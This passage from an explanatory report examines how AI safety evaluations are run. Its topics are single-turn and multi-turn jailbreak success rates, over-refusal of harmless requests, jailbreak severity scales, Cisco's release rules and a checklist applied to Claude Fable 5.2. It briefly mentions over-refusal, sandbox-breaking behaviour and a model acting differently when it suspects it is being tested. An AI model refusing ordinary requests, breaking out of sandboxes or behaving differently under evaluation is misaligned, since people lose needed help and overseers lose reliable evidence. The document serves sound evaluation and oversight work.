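Under this definition, a refusal rate can be misleading whether it is high or low. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a refusal test but fail the people who most need a reply. Ryan quotes Anthropic's view that in a crisis "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Anthropic also wants models to help with legitimate requests about biology and cybersecurity while withholding operational details that would enable harm. It therefore recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and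 refusal of harmless ones.

A refusal rate that covers only opening messages also misses the failure by the fifth message that Anthropic warns about.

Anthropic asks developers to prioritize three steps: deciding what to measure before testing, checking automatic graders against human experts, and reporting statistical uncertainty. It also asks them to record the test's configuration so that others can repeat it, because small choices, such as the order of multiple-choice answers, can change the result. A reader can use this advice to judge whether a test was run competently, but not to decide how low the failure rate needs to be, which depends on the product and the harm.

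Safety tests can cause incidents, especially when the usual safeguards are off. Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access after some of its own tests caused incidents. A company buying a product that browses the web should therefore ask when the developer last tested it with web access.

### What outside bodies ask for

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Ferreira describes four scores that add up to a rating from low to critical.

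| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run it, and it is mostly automated |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending or special access | Anyone can look it up |

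None of the dimensions measures the number of turns, although multi-turn jailbreaks are well known. *Explained*, Kumari's news guide to the framework, mentions a Microsoft technique that works in fewer than ten exchanges. The length of a conversation can affect the rating indirectly, since a jailbreak that needs an expert to steer every message would score low on ease of deployment, while one that a program can carry out would score high. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but the scale rates jailbreaks that someone has already found, so it can't show how thoroughly a developer looked for them. It also covers only cybersecurity, and the Forum advises against relying on it during the comment period, which runs until December 21.

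Anthropic's July draft uses almost the same dimensions and has no score for turns either. It measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. If a jailbreak had led a model to find a well-known software flaw in 2021, before any scanner could, it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today. The severity ratings of a model's jailbreaks can therefore fall even if the model hasn't changed.

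Official rules are even less specific. The US standards agency NIST calls for adversarial testing in its AI Risk Management Framework and the accompanying profile for generative AI. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require robustness and cybersecurity testing for high-risk systems from December 2027. Cisco points out that these texts don't specify whether the tests should use single messages or conversations, so compliance is little evidence of how a model will behave at the sixth turn of a conversation.

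The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, discusses the code alongside California's Senate Bill 53 and the safety policies of 12 companies. The policies METR first compared in 2024 all used capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help develop biological weapons. These thresholds mark when a model has become dangerous enough to need attention, but they don't measure whether its safeguards last for 20 turns. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) calls the field of safeguards nascent and documents the known limitations of its members' methods.

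Without an official standard for testing models in conversation, a buyer has to rely more on who tested the model. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

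Testing companies often work for the developers they rate. Gray Swan (2026) conducts private evaluations for AI labs but says it funds its public ones itself and keeps full editorial control. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks in its new public tracker with Nvidia, which also makes models. Even so, one of Nvidia's models had the worst rate on prompt injection, 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The same article gives the best model's rate as 2.3% "within 15 attacks", so readers know how many attempts were allowed. In the tracker's tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weakened under sustained pressure, which a test with one message per goal would miss.

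FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard, a set of attacks that any leading model should withstand. As *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* explains, a model that fails can be broken with publicly documented techniques, but one that passes isn't necessarily secure. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two models, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* limits that finding to the scope of FAR.AI's testing.

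A lack of published jailbreaks is weaker evidence of robustness than either kind of test. Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

### Cisco's three release rules

After studying 15 models, Cisco proposed three rules for deciding whether to release or deploy a model. The rules are more concrete than the official guidance, but each has a weakness that a company could fix.

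The first rule is to publish the multi-turn attack success rate for each of five broad attack tactics with every release, because a model with a low average may still be weak against one tactic. Each rate needs a margin of error. Cisco's study had about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, or roughly 93 per tactic. At a 25% success rate, the margin would be about ±9 percentage points even if the attacks were independent.

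Under the second rule, a company holds a release for review if the ASR rises by more than 3 points for any of the three most effective attack procedures or the three weakest content types. Cisco chose 3 points to exceed the largest single-turn margin in its study, ±2.11 points. But that margin applies to one model's result on all 2,006 prompts, whereas the rule compares two releases on a small part of the test. If the ASR is $p$ and each release faces $n$ different prompts, the margin for the change is

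$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The most effective procedure had an ASR of 37.5% across the 15 models. At that rate, a margin of 3 points requires about 2,000 prompts for this procedure alone. With 200 prompts, the measured ASR of an unchanged model would rise by more than 3 points by chance about 27% of the time, and the rule applies to six such figures. Using the same prompts for both releases would reduce the noise, as would a threshold that depends on the number of prompts. At an ASR of 5%, about 400 prompts would be enough for a 3-point margin.

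A more basic limitation of the second rule for a chatbot is that Cisco drew its lists of procedures and content types from the single-turn results. A new release could therefore become much worse in multi-turn conversations and still pass.

The third rule does address conversations. It calls for a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn ASRs differ by more than 15 points in either direction. In Cisco's study, it flags eight of the 15 models, including the three Nova models that resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones.

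A large drop in ASR from single-turn to multi-turn testing suggests that the multi-turn attacker was weak or that the two tests had different goals. A multi-turn attacker can always open with the message that works best on its own, so if the goals are the same and each attack is a whole conversation, a competent attacker should do at least as well with more turns. The reviewer should check the test before praising the model. The high single-turn ASR is also a problem, since anyone can send one message.

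The rule can't replace limits on the two rates. A model that fails half of both tests has a gap of zero and passes. A model can also stop being flagged because it got worse. GPT-5.4 had a single-turn ASR of 2.74% and a multi-turn ASR of 24.68%, a gap of almost 22 points. If its single-turn ASR rose to 10% and nothing else changed, the gap would shrink to 14.68 points and the rule would no longer flag it. The gap also grows with the number of tries in the multi-turn test, so a 15-point gap isn't comparable between tests that allow different numbers of tries. The rule is easy to apply and useful for deciding when to look closer, but a company should also set a maximum for each rate and fix the number of tries.

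### A checklist applied to Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer the model to everyone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the safeguards block far fewer requests than before and that Anthropic says they are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. The table applies seven questions to the claim of robustness.

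| Question | Answer for "as robust as Fable 5.1" |
|---|---|
| Does the claim cover the model or the product, and which harms? | The product's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. It says nothing about self-harm or fraud, for example. |
| Who attacked, and could they adapt to the replies? | The claim doesn't specify. |
| How many turns, retries and restarts did they have? | The claim doesn't specify. |
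| Who judged the results, and did they read whole conversations? | The claim doesn't specify. |
| How large is the margin of error? | The claim gives none, though "as robust as" needs one. |
| What happened to legitimate requests? | Early testing recorded about 55% fewer blocks, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. |
| Did anyone independent check? | UK AISI, METR and one other organization tested the underlying model before release. That is different from testing the classifiers. |

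The number of blocks is the most specific evidence here, but it can't show that robustness stayed the same. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were real attacks and 900 were harmless. A 55% reduction leaves 450 blocks. If these include all 100 attacks, false alarms have fallen from 900 to 350 and the new safeguards are better. If the 450 blocks include only 40 of the attacks, 60 now get through. Anthropic would have to run the same attacks against both versions to tell the two cases apart.

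Even that comparison might not show that the two versions are equally robust. If 300 independent attacks on each version all failed, the true ASR of either could still be as high as about 1%, so one version might let through ten times as many attacks as the other without the test detecting it.

The test would also have to include conversations with the complete product. When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request, an older Claude model replies instead, so one conversation can contain replies from both models. Testing either model alone would miss any failure that depends on this mix of replies. Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, except Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. That makes it harder to predict from tests how the model itself will behave in ordinary use, though it matters less for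 the classifiers.

A buyer can reasonably accept that Fable 5.2 interrupts legitimate work less often, but the claim that it is equally robust needs more support. The buyer should check the system card for side-by-side attack results with turn limits and margins of error, and ask Anthropic for anything missing. Until then, the buyer should treat the claim as Anthropic's own judgment.
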